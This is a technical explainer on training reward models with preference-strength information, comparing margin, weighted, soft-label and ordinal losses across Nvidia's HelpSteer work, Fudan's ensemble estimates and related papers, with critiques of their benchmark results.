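A training experiment gives better evidence that the filter helps. When Nvidia put back the pairs with a wide spread, the RewardBench score of its best reward model, before a final adjustment, fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When it also used every annotation instead of the three most similar, the score fell to 92.3. This suggests that the discarded annotations were noisier on average, at least for finding a clear winner. RewardBench consists mostly of pairs with a clear winner, so these scores don't measure how the filter affected the values reflected in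 the model's ratings of contested pairs.

### Weighting a pair instead of adding a margin

Nvidia compared three losses for training on these labels. Here m is the preference strength of 1, 2 or 3.

- Plain Bradley–Terry: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin Bradley–Terry, from Llama 2: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled Bradley–Terry, which Nvidia introduced: −m log σ(Δ)

The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data and a "slightly better" pair once. Its push on Δ is therefore m times that of the plain loss. For a pair with strength 3, the three losses push with these sizes:

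| Δ | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At Δ = 1, the margin and scaled losses push about equally hard. By Δ = 4, the scaled loss has nearly stopped pushing, while the margin loss pushes five times as hard because Δ is only 1 point past the margin. When the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, the scaled loss pushes harder. Its push can approach 3, while that of the margin loss can never exceed 1. The scaled loss therefore concentrates on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, while the margin loss keeps pushing on strong preferences that the model already gets right.

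Wang and colleagues make a related argument based on the size of the losses. At Δ = 1 and strength 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, and they suggest that such a high loss on a correct ranking could lead the model away from that ranking. This seems unlikely to happen directly, because the slope of the margin loss always pushes the chosen score up relative to the rejected one. A more plausible problem is that well-separated pairs take up part of each update that could have gone to pairs the model still gets wrong.

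They also argue that the scaled loss is more robust to annotation errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences. Slight preferences make up about 43% of the pairs that survive the filter, but they have about 24% of the total weight under the scaled loss, judging from the published mean and standard deviation of the preferences. Scaling matters mainly through these relative weights. Multiplying every loss by the same number would have changed little, because Nvidia used the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts its step size to the recent size of the gradients.

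The weights also favor some kinds of difference over others. Nvidia's guidelines reserved "slightly better" for pairs of responses that did not differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions. "Much better" was for cases such as a correct answer against a wrong one. Giving "much better" pairs a weight of 3 therefore increases the influence of correctness relative to style. Most developers probably want this, but it means the weighting reflects a value judgment as well as correcting for noise.

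Unlike a margin, the scaled loss does not exaggerate a majority when preferences on both sides are equally strong. When their strengths differ, the loss mixes the number of people on each side with the strength of their preferences. Suppose that in a group of similar pairs, 40% of labels favor A with strength 3 and 60% favor B with strength 1. The total weights are 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) is 1.2/1.8, or 67% in favor of A. A reward model trained this way would give A the higher score even though most labels favor B.

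The scaled loss also makes the last step of the filter redundant, because a pair with a strength of 0 would have a weight of 0 and would not affect training. Using such pairs to teach the model that two responses are equally good would require a different loss.

### The RewardBench results of 2024

Nvidia trained each version from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It also repeated the comparison starting from the regression model trained to predict helpfulness, which scored 93.0 on its own.

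| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| After regression on helpfulness | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss performed best both times, and it was the only one to improve on the regression model. Extrapolating the change in the model's weights beyond the point where training had stopped then raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard on October 1, 2024.

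Regression alone did slightly better than training with the scaled loss from scratch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than whether training makes full use of the strength information. This fits the results, though the gain from combining the two suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks.

The gaps between the losses are small, and the way Nvidia selected the scores makes them hard to interpret. For each loss, it tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Reporting the highest test score favors whichever loss varies most between runs. When models were trained from scratch, the plain loss did best at the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might have improved its score. Nvidia reported no repeated runs to show how much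 scores vary by chance.

The comparison after regression is cleaner because all three losses did best at the same learning rate. In that comparison, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 2.8 points on harder chat, 1.3 on reasoning and 0.6 on safety, but scored 0.9 lower on ordinary chat. The results were less even when training from scratch, with the scaled loss scoring 3.2 points higher on harder chat and 2.7 higher on safety but 1.9 lower on reasoning.

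Nvidia also tried only one set of margins. Its values of 1, 2 and 3 match the upper levels of Meta's large schedule, but Meta got about the same accuracy, with less distortion of the scores, from margins a third of that size. Smaller margins might have narrowed the gap with weighting. The results come from a single base model and fewer than 7,000 training pairs, so they are modest evidence that weighting works better than a margin.

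The advantage did not clearly carry over to language models. Nvidia built DPO versions of all three losses and judged the scaled one best, but the differences in score were smaller than the uncertainty. On Arena Hard, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly 3 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

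### HelpSteer3 and the move away from a single score

In 2025 Nvidia replaced the attribute ratings with written feedback. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each response, beginning with how helpful it was overall, and other annotators edited responses using that feedback. Nvidia wanted to train one model to criticize a draft and another to improve it. Nvidia again kept the three most similar judgments and dropped responses on which even those differed widely.

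*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added comparisons for the same prompts, which cover general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The scale and filtering rules stayed almost the same, although a single "neither response is valid" rating now removed a pair. Nvidia released the pairs whose ratings average to zero but still did not train on them. The reported kappa of 0.890 includes those pairs, so the comparable figure for the earlier dataset is probably 0.843.

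The larger dataset shows a problem with treating preference strength as a fixed unit. Scale AI's annotators labeled the three English subsets, and their combined preferences cluster around "better" in both directions. Annotators from another company, Translated, labeled the multilingual subset, and their preferences cluster around zero. Nvidia suggests that the companies may have trained annotators to use the scale differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and produced more similar responses. If the training differed, the scaled loss gives more weight to an English pair than to an equally clear multilingual one because of who labeled it.

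By then Nvidia considered RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores exceeded 95%, and some of its pairs contained giveaways, such as final answers formatted differently in correct and incorrect solutions. Nvidia switched to RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, and JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions.

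The reward model that led RewardBench in 2024 could still be misled by style. It scored 70.7% on RM-Bench overall, but 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing, on the hard part, where the wrong response has the advantage in style.

Models trained on the new data did better, but some favored longer responses much more than others. When both responses were concise, the model trained on the English subsets picked the correct one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong response was longer. The model trained on the multilingual subset dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Nvidia used the scaled loss and the same filter for both, so the difference must come mainly from the data. The weaker multilingual preferences could be part of the reason, but the prompts, responses and annotators also differed. The English model was still better for training a language model. Training with it raised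 Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual model.

Nvidia kept the scaled loss because of the 2024 results and did not publish a new comparison with the margin loss. Nvidia's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the dataset for DPO, keeps only the direction of each preference, not its strength. When the preference is zero, the code enters Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response. The loss on that pair is then constant, so the model learns nothing from it, not even that the two responses are about equally good.

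Later in 2025, Nvidia tried dropping strength from the labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, argue that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and that annotators interpret words such as "slightly" differently. They used a language model to turn the HelpSteer3 feedback into yes-or-no judgments on specific principles, such as whether a response is clear. They kept a principle only if every other annotator's feedback on that response contained a similar one, which cut the number of judgments from about 1.2 million to 100,000.

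They also varied how similar the principles had to be, a more direct test of the agreement filter's strictness than the earlier ablation. A looser threshold than the default left 95,000 training samples and gave 82.8% on RM-Bench, the default left 33,000 and gave 83.6%, and a stricter one left 11,000 and gave 81.9%. Requiring more agreement helped up to a point, but then the loss of data seems to have outweighed the gain in consistency.

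A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses scored 78.5%. The new model scored 5 points higher, partly because it receives a principle suited to each test category, such as accuracy or clarity. With accuracy as the principle for every category, it scored 81.9%. The Bradley–Terry model trained only on multilingual pairs had already reached 82.4%, so the choice of data may matter as much as the form of the labels.

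HelpSteer3 appears to be the latest public dataset in the series. Nvidia has since used it to train generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they score a response. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the training signal compares the model's predicted preference ranking and helpfulness scores with the correct ones, so both comparisons and ratings are again prediction targets. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) combines HelpSteer3 with more recent human preferences. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also mentions newly collected preference data but doesn't name a new HelpSteer release.

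## Estimating preference strength with reward models

Most preference datasets record only which response won. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, HH-RLHF, contains about 170,000 comparisons with no strength ratings. A developer who wants a margin or weight for each pair has to estimate it, for example by training reward models on the data and measuring the gap between the scores they give the two responses.

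### Ten reward models vote on each pair

For *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University (a different group from Nvidia's) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, holding out 10% of the pairs for validation. All ten used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the same training pairs, but in different random orders. Each model then scored both responses in every pair. If Δ₁ to Δ₁₀ are the ten reward differences, chosen minus rejected, the estimated strength of the preference is their mean:

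μ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10.

The standard deviation of the ten values measures how much the models disagree. Three pairs show the range:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Setting up a running routine | A clarifying question | Another clarifying question | 0.003 | 0.22 |
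| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The mean is below zero for about 25% of the training pairs. On those pairs, the models give a higher average score to the response that the annotator rejected, even after training on the annotator's label. In OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons, the share is about 15%.

The standard deviation is a poor measure of ambiguity. Because the ten models differ only in the order of their training data, it measures how much a score depends on that order. It is smallest for the running question, where annotators would probably be most divided. Across the dataset, it is steady in the middle of the range and rises at both ends. The training methods that Wang and colleagues later tested use only the mean.

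As a check on the estimates, GPT-4 labeled the validation pairs, which were then sorted by estimated strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest. The estimate therefore predicts whether another judge will agree with a label. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% figure applies to the most extreme cases and is little evidence about pairs just below zero.

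### Training on one band at a time

Wang and colleagues next divided the training data into ten equal bands by estimated preference strength and trained a reward model from scratch on each. They also tried several treatments on individual bands. Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses, soft labels replace the certain winner with a probability, and adaptive margins use the estimated strength as the margin.

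| Band | Original labels | Flipped labels | Soft labels | Adaptive margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing | About as good as normal data | Less overfitting when applied to the lowest 10% | Helped after flipping, most of all with soft labels |
| 20–40% | About 50% accuracy | Not tested | Almost no effect | Slight gain |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best band | Not tested | Less overfitting | Minor gain alone, larger with soft labels |

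The highest band did worse than some of the bands below it because the model overfitted. Its training loss quickly fell towards zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that these pairs contain simple surface patterns that let the model identify the preferred response without learning much about quality.

They call the lowest 20% "incorrect" data. Random mistakes would have produced a model with about 50% accuracy, so a model that does worse than guessing must have learned a consistent pattern that contradicts the rest of the data. That pattern may not be an error. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer concise answers and 25% prefer detailed ones. The ten models would learn to favor concise answers, and the lowest bands would consist mostly of pairs in which the detailed answer won. A model trained on those bands would favor detail and do worse than guessing on the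 validation set. Flipping the labels would correct its accuracy, even though every annotator had reported a real preference.

### What each treatment does to a divided group

The adaptive-margin loss is

−log σ(Δ − μ).

Both of the group's papers print μ outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, but their text describes the version above. Unlike Llama 2's margins, μ can be negative. A negative margin weakens the push towards the recorded winner. At Δ = 0, the push has a strength of 0.12 when μ = −2, compared with 0.50 under the plain loss. The push never changes direction, so the model still learns from a wrong label, but more slowly.

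In a follow-up published in the Findings of EMNLP 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, combined soft labels and margins into one loss:

−σ(μ) log σ(Δ) − (1 − σ(μ)) log σ(−Δ).

For each pair, this loss is lowest when Δ equals μ. A pair with a negative μ therefore trains the model to prefer the rejected response.

The treatments have quite different effects on pairs that divide people. Take a large group of pairs that look alike to the models, in which 70% of annotators prefer A. If the ten models are calibrated, μ is 0.85 when the annotator chose A and −0.85 when the annotator chose B. A new reward model trained on this group would end up as follows:

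| Training method | Final reward difference | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.85 | 70% |
| Flipping every pair with negative μ | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |
| Adaptive margin | 1.69 | 84% |
| Soft labels based on μ | 0.85 | 70% |

Flipping turns a 70% majority into a unanimous one. The adaptive margin doubles the reward difference, whatever the size of the majority. Doubling every difference leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and has the same effect on the ideal language model as halving the penalty weight β. If adaptive margins improve accuracy, the improvement must come from how the model learns from limited data, since the ranking would be the same with unlimited data.

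Soft labels preserve the majority, but a drawback is that the annotator's label no longer matters by itself. The new reward model learns to reproduce the average of ten earlier reward models, and annotators influence it only through those models. If someone swapped the recorded winner and loser after the ten models had finished training, μ and Δ would both change sign and the loss would stay the same.

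### Results after reinforcement learning

For the follow-up, the Fudan group trained language models with each kind of reward model. GPT-4-turbo then compared the language models' responses with those of a model trained on ordinary rewards, using 100 prompts per test. The table shows wins and losses but not ties.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
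| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels based on μ | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Flipping and soft labels made a large difference to harmlessness and little or none to helpfulness, where a result of 24–16 could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts were especially noisy. They also mention that the two goals may conflict, which could account for some of the apparent noise. HH-RLHF mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with those made for harmlessness, so a refusal can be the right choice in one part of the data and wrong in another. On summaries, where fewer labels looked wrong, the margin contributed more.

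All four methods also beat ordinary training on two general tests of chat ability. Scores on MT-bench rose from 5.82 to between 6.11 and 6.32, and on Arena-Hard from 50 to between 52.0 and 55.3. Their Arena-Hard responses were 5–14% longer, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward length.

In the earlier paper, Wang and colleagues set the penalty to zero and found that models trained with plain or margin-based rewards drifted from their starting point quickly and erratically late in training, while those trained with flipped or soft labels drifted steadily. Every experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, and estimating preference strengths required ten extra training runs.

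### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new kind of annotation, in which the annotator sees two preference pairs with known winners and picks the pair whose winner is further ahead. People tend to be more consistent when comparing things than when placing them on a scale. MACBETH, a decision-analysis method from the 1990s, already builds numerical scales from similar judgments.

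The answer supplies a margin. If the first preference is stronger than the second, the reward difference in the first pair should be larger, so the loss is

−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

Training treats Δ_weak as a fixed number during each update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. Chittepu and colleagues also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model, because training was unstable without these measures. They applied the method to DPO, where Δ comes from the language model's own probabilities.

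Their main experiment used about 60,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. The researchers used the difference between the two scores as the true strength of each preference and generated 120,000 comparisons between preferences in two ways. Iterative sampling matched every pair with two weaker ones, so each pair served as the stronger preference twice. Random sampling drew two pairs at a time and labeled the stronger. Under random sampling, the strongest pairs serve as the stronger preference about four times each, those in the middle about twice, and the weakest almost never.

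The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model called UltraRM judged the win rates against plain DPO.

| Training method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4 |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0 |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3 |
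| Random sampling | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2 |

Iterative sampling was much better at predicting which response won, but random sampling produced better responses. The trade-off also appeared with an 8-billion-parameter model, where iterative sampling had 82% accuracy and a 56% win rate, compared with 71% and 63% for random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues found that iterative sampling got more of the weak preferences right at the expense of strong ones. That raises accuracy on a test set full of weak preferences, but errors on strong preferences harm the responses more. This supports Touvron and colleagues' untested claim that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most. It also goes against Nvidia's preference for weights over margins, at least for DPO, since the margin produced much better responses here.

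Random sampling's advantage over ordinary margins is less certain, because the win rates of 62.4% and 61.3% each have an error range of more than a point. The gap was wider in an experiment with 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly. Random sampling won 62.2% of the time and score-based margins 56.9%, although their AlpacaEval scores were within the error ranges. Random sampling uses twice as many training examples, but that doesn't seem to explain its advantage. When the researchers trained the other methods for a second pass over the data, the best reached only 59.5%.

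When Chittepu and colleagues flipped the strength labels at random, the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly, even at a flip rate of 50%, where the labels contain no information about strength. In a second test, they made mistakes more likely when two preferences had similar strength. At the highest noise setting, if two score differences are 2 points apart, the label is right only 53% of the time. The method's accuracy still rose, from 80.6% to 84.3%. The gain in accuracy therefore can't depend much on knowing which preference is stronger. The evidence on response quality is mixed, because win rates fell with random flips but held steady or rose slightly in the second test.

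UltraRM is also a questionable judge because its training data included UltraFeedback, the source of the preferences. No human has yet provided the new kind of annotation. The claim that people would find this kind of annotation easier than a rating scale is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

### Evidence for keeping the plain loss

Estimated margins seem to help large reward models less than small ones. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used the average reward difference in each training batch as the margin, and applied it only to pairs whose own difference was below that average. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 58.9% to 65.2% for a model with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for one with 7 billion.

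This method emphasizes pairs with small or negative reward differences, while the Fudan group's margin emphasizes pairs with large ones. Both groups report better accuracy. If opposite uses of estimated strength both help, some of the benefit probably comes from effects on training that don't depend on each pair's strength. Qin and colleagues also tested margins based on GPT-4's ratings of preference strength, and these raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by 0.9 points.

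The main evidence against changing the loss comes from a larger model. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 80,000 pairs with each of eight losses and compared the RewardBench scores.

| Loss | What it changes | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | – | 93.8 |
| Temperature | Divides Δ by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | Gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong | 93.6 |
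| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-equal scores | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Stops pushing once Δ reaches a fixed margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Changes the curve of the loss | 92.9 |
| Margin with squared error | Pulls every Δ to the same value | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it | 87.6 |

The plain loss ranked first, but the top five losses are hard to tell apart. Dividing Δ by a constant barely changes what a reward model can learn, since the model can compensate by scaling its scores. Yet this division lowered the score on ordinary chat from 95.8 to 94.3 and raised the safety score from 92.0 to 92.7, so differences of that size between the other losses may not mean much either.

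None of these losses uses a separate estimate of each pair's preference strength. The hinge and squared-error losses apply the same margin to every pair, and focal loss uses the model's current reward difference. The experiment is good evidence that a generic margin doesn't improve a strong model trained on clean data, but it doesn't test the Fudan group's method or Nvidia's weights.

A strength estimate would also have been of little use with this data. Nearly three-quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a synthetic collection that pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt, using scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, so few of those pairs are likely to be near-ties.

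Later alternatives include *APLOT* (2025), which sets adaptive margins using optimal transport, a mathematical way of comparing distributions, and *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which adjusts margins during training to handle subjective pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes Ada-Pref, which learns a separate scaling factor for each pair, with smaller factors for ambiguous ones, and notes that a model trained with the plain loss already learns some of this variation implicitly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a comparison loss based on INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers had GPT-4o grade each preference. This loss is multiplied by 1, 3 or 10. The paper calls these multipliers margins, but they work as weights, like Nvidia's but on a steeper scale.

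### When the models share the data's biases

If a reward model learns a bias from its training data, its estimates of preference strength will also be biased. For example, if annotators tended to pick longer responses, the ten models will assign high strength to pairs in which the longer response won and negative strength to many pairs in which an annotator preferred a short, correct answer. Training with margins based on these estimates then reinforces the bias, and flipping the labels of negative-strength pairs removes evidence against it. Averaging the ten models' estimates doesn't correct the bias, because all ten learned from the same labels.

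In the clearest example of an annotator error, the models scored a paragraph of study advice far above "That's a tough one." That ranking was surely right, but a model that rewarded only length would have produced the same one. The overfitting in the highest band also suggests that the pairs that are easiest for the models are partly those with the most obvious surface cues.

The validation results also suggest that some of the suspect labels contain information. The plain reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the models trained with flipped or soft labels when tested on the original human labels, but not when tested on labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the plain model was fitting noise, but learning random mistakes wouldn't help a model predict random mistakes in other pairs. Unless the difference was chance, the plain model had learned a consistent pattern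 in how these annotators choose that GPT-4's labels don't reflect. That pattern could be a common mistake or a legitimate preference.

Liu and colleagues filtered Skywork's data in this way, keeping only those adversarial safety pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. This improved safety scores but removed every pair in that group that could have corrected the earlier model. In the Magpie data, they noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter model higher than those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected a bias and lowered the scores of the smaller model's responses by hand. They could spot the problem only because they knew from outside information which models were stronger.

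Other models provide a partly independent check. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, compares the Fudan approach, using eight reward models, with votes from public reward models and scores from GPT-4o. Public reward models may have learned from the same labels, because one widely used training mixture of about 700,000 pairs includes HH-RLHF. GPT-4o is less likely to share the biases of one group of annotators, but it has its own.

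Fresh human judgments would be a better test. A developer could draw pairs at random from every band and show each one to at least five new annotators, without revealing the original label or the estimated strength. In the lowest band, near-unanimous votes against the recorded winner would confirm an error and justify flipping the label. A split of around 65 to 35 against the recorded winner would mean the label was a minority preference, and the share of votes would be a better target than a flipped label. If most of the new annotators agreed with the recorded winner, the models would be wrong.

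To look for a length bias, the developer could then separate the pairs in each band by whether the longer or the shorter response won. If, within a band, the winner gets a smaller share of the votes when it is the longer response, the models are overrating length. The developer would still need to directly check pairs that depend on facts or code, since new annotators may make the same mistakes.

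## Predicting the rating itself: ordinal regression and models with ties

A developer who uses a margin or a weight has to choose by hand how large it should be for a rating such as "much better". Ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, avoids that choice by treating the rating as the outcome to predict. The reward model then implies a probability for each possible rating, and training makes the recorded ratings as probable as possible. The idea predates reward models; the statistician Alan Agresti published a paper on ordinal paired comparisons in 1992, which is cited in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

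### Cutting the line into ratings

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, work out the method for reward models. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. Thresholds cut the line of possible values of Δ into intervals, one for each rating. HelpSteer's averaged labels have seven levels, from "B much better" through a tie to "A much better", so they need six thresholds. One way to picture the model is that an annotator perceives Δ plus some random noise and reports the interval in which that impression falls. If the noise is logistic, the probability of a given rating is

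σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ).

Suppose the thresholds are −4, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 4, and A scores 1 higher than B. The likelihood loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded rating.

| Recorded rating | Interval | Probability at Δ = 1 | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 4 | 4.7% | 3.05 | −0.95 |
| A better | 2 to 4 | 22.2% | 1.51 | −0.68 |
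| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35.4% | 1.04 | −0.11 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 1.63 | +0.44 |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 13.5% | 2.00 | +0.77 |
| B better | −4 to −2 | 4.1% | 3.20 | +0.95 |
| B much better | below −4 | 0.7% | 5.01 | +0.99 |

For every rating except the two extremes, the loss is lowest at the middle of the rating's interval. A label of "A slightly better" pulls Δ towards 1.25 and a tie pulls it towards 0, so the score gap in these pairs does not grow indefinitely. For "A much better", the loss simplifies to −log σ(Δ − 4), which is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 4, except that the margin is learned during training along with the other thresholds.

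Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss. It treats each threshold as a separate question, whether Δ should be above or below it, and adds up six ordinary logistic losses. In the example, it equals 1.09 if the label is "A slightly better" and 11.09 if the label is "B much better", against 1.04 and 5.01 for the likelihood loss. It therefore punishes distant mistakes more heavily, but it doesn't define a probability for each rating. (The formula printed in the paper puts "A slightly better" in the tie interval. This is probably a slip in the notation, but if the code did the same, it would have put this loss at a disadvantage.)

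Learning the thresholds creates a new problem, because there may be no best finite solution. If the reward model has placed every training pair in the correct interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds raises the probability it assigns to every correct rating, which lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further. Afsharrad and colleagues saw the thresholds keep growing during training and stopped the growth by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds.

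Conflicting ratings on similar pairs would also limit the scale, because a confident prediction incurs a large loss on any label that contradicts it. But the researchers trained for eight passes over datasets as small as 8,677 pairs, which gives a large model many chances to memorize individual ratings. A drawback of the penalty is that the size of Δ then depends partly on the penalty's strength, which the developer must still set by hand.

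### Uneven gains over hand-set losses

The main experiments used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. Averaging the published scores over those six combinations gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
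| Likelihood, free thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds had the best average on both tests, by 1 to 2 points. It beat all three hand-set losses in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. Its largest lead was 4.1 points, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench. With Zephyr in place of Llama, it scored 3.9 points lower than soft labels. The other two ordinal versions did no better on average than the margin loss.

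Each score comes from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The researchers moved a share of the training ratings up or down by one level at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with no ratings moved, 80.8% with 75% moved, and 84.6% with all moved. More noise shouldn't help, so differences of 3 or 4 points may be chance. The tables also leave out the plain loss, which did best in Skywork's comparison of eight losses.

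This noise test also casts doubt on how much the exact rating matters for ranking. Moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses the winner. If accuracy holds up when every rating is off by one, the benchmark scores can't depend much on the difference between "better" and "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues say that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias, but the shifts in this test went up and down equally often, so they mostly cancel out across similar pairs. An annotator who always overstates the strength of a preference would be a harder test.

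That case is realistic, because HelpSteer3's two annotation companies seem to have used the scale differently. The ordinal model could be extended to learn separate thresholds for each company, so that "better" could correspond to a different range of Δ for each. With hand-set weights, there is no comparable way to learn this adjustment from data.

Free thresholds let "A much better" and "B much better" begin at different distances from zero. They did worse than symmetric thresholds in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is unsurprising because the A and B labels are arbitrary, so the extra freedom can only capture a preference for one position on the screen.

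### How well the model predicts ratings

The ordinal model can also predict the rating itself. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the Llama version predicted the exact rating about 55% of the time and was within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, those figures fell to 29.7% and 72.5%.

Wang and colleagues report that about 22% of HelpSteer2's averaged preferences are ties and 33% are slight preferences. Always answering "tie", without reading the responses, would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly does better than this baseline, though not by a huge amount.

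Afsharrad and colleagues instead compare it with reward models trained using hand-set losses, to which they added thresholds after training. The best of these models predicted the rating to within one level on only 48.7% of test pairs, which is worse than always predicting a tie. This is probably because they fitted the thresholds on training pairs, where overfitting had enlarged the reward differences. The margin model was within one level on 77.8% of the training pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test of whether the thresholds and reward model need to be trained together.

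A similar problem affects the result on the severity of errors. When the plain model misranked a RewardBench pair, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small, and halving every score would halve this measure without correcting any rankings. A better measure would divide the gap on misranked pairs by the typical gap on correctly ranked ones. The ordinal model did make 35% fewer errors (282 against 433), and that count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

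The model has a more basic limit for pairs that divide people, because it assumes the same spread of ratings around every Δ. If annotators split evenly between "A much better" and "B much better", the best fit is still Δ = 0, as with the plain loss. With the thresholds above, the model would predict that only 4% of annotators choose either extreme, when all of them did. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats each response's score as a random quantity instead of a fixed number, which could in principle allow a wider spread for some pairs than others.

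### The "wisdom of the crowd" argument for finer ratings

Another line of work turns each rating into a soft target, as Apple did. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume only that these targets are right on average, which they call the "wisdom of the crowd" assumption. If 80% of the population prefers A, labels from randomly chosen annotators should average 0.8, whichever scale they use.

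Suppose annotators can answer 0 (B is better), 0.5 (a tie) or 1 (A is better). An average of 0.8 could come from 60% of them choosing A and 40% declaring a tie. If they can only answer 0 or 1, the same average requires 80% to choose A and 20% to choose B. Because the loss is linear in the label, both scales give the same expected loss and, given unlimited data, the same best reward model. But the variance of a single label is 0.16 with two levels and 0.06 with three.

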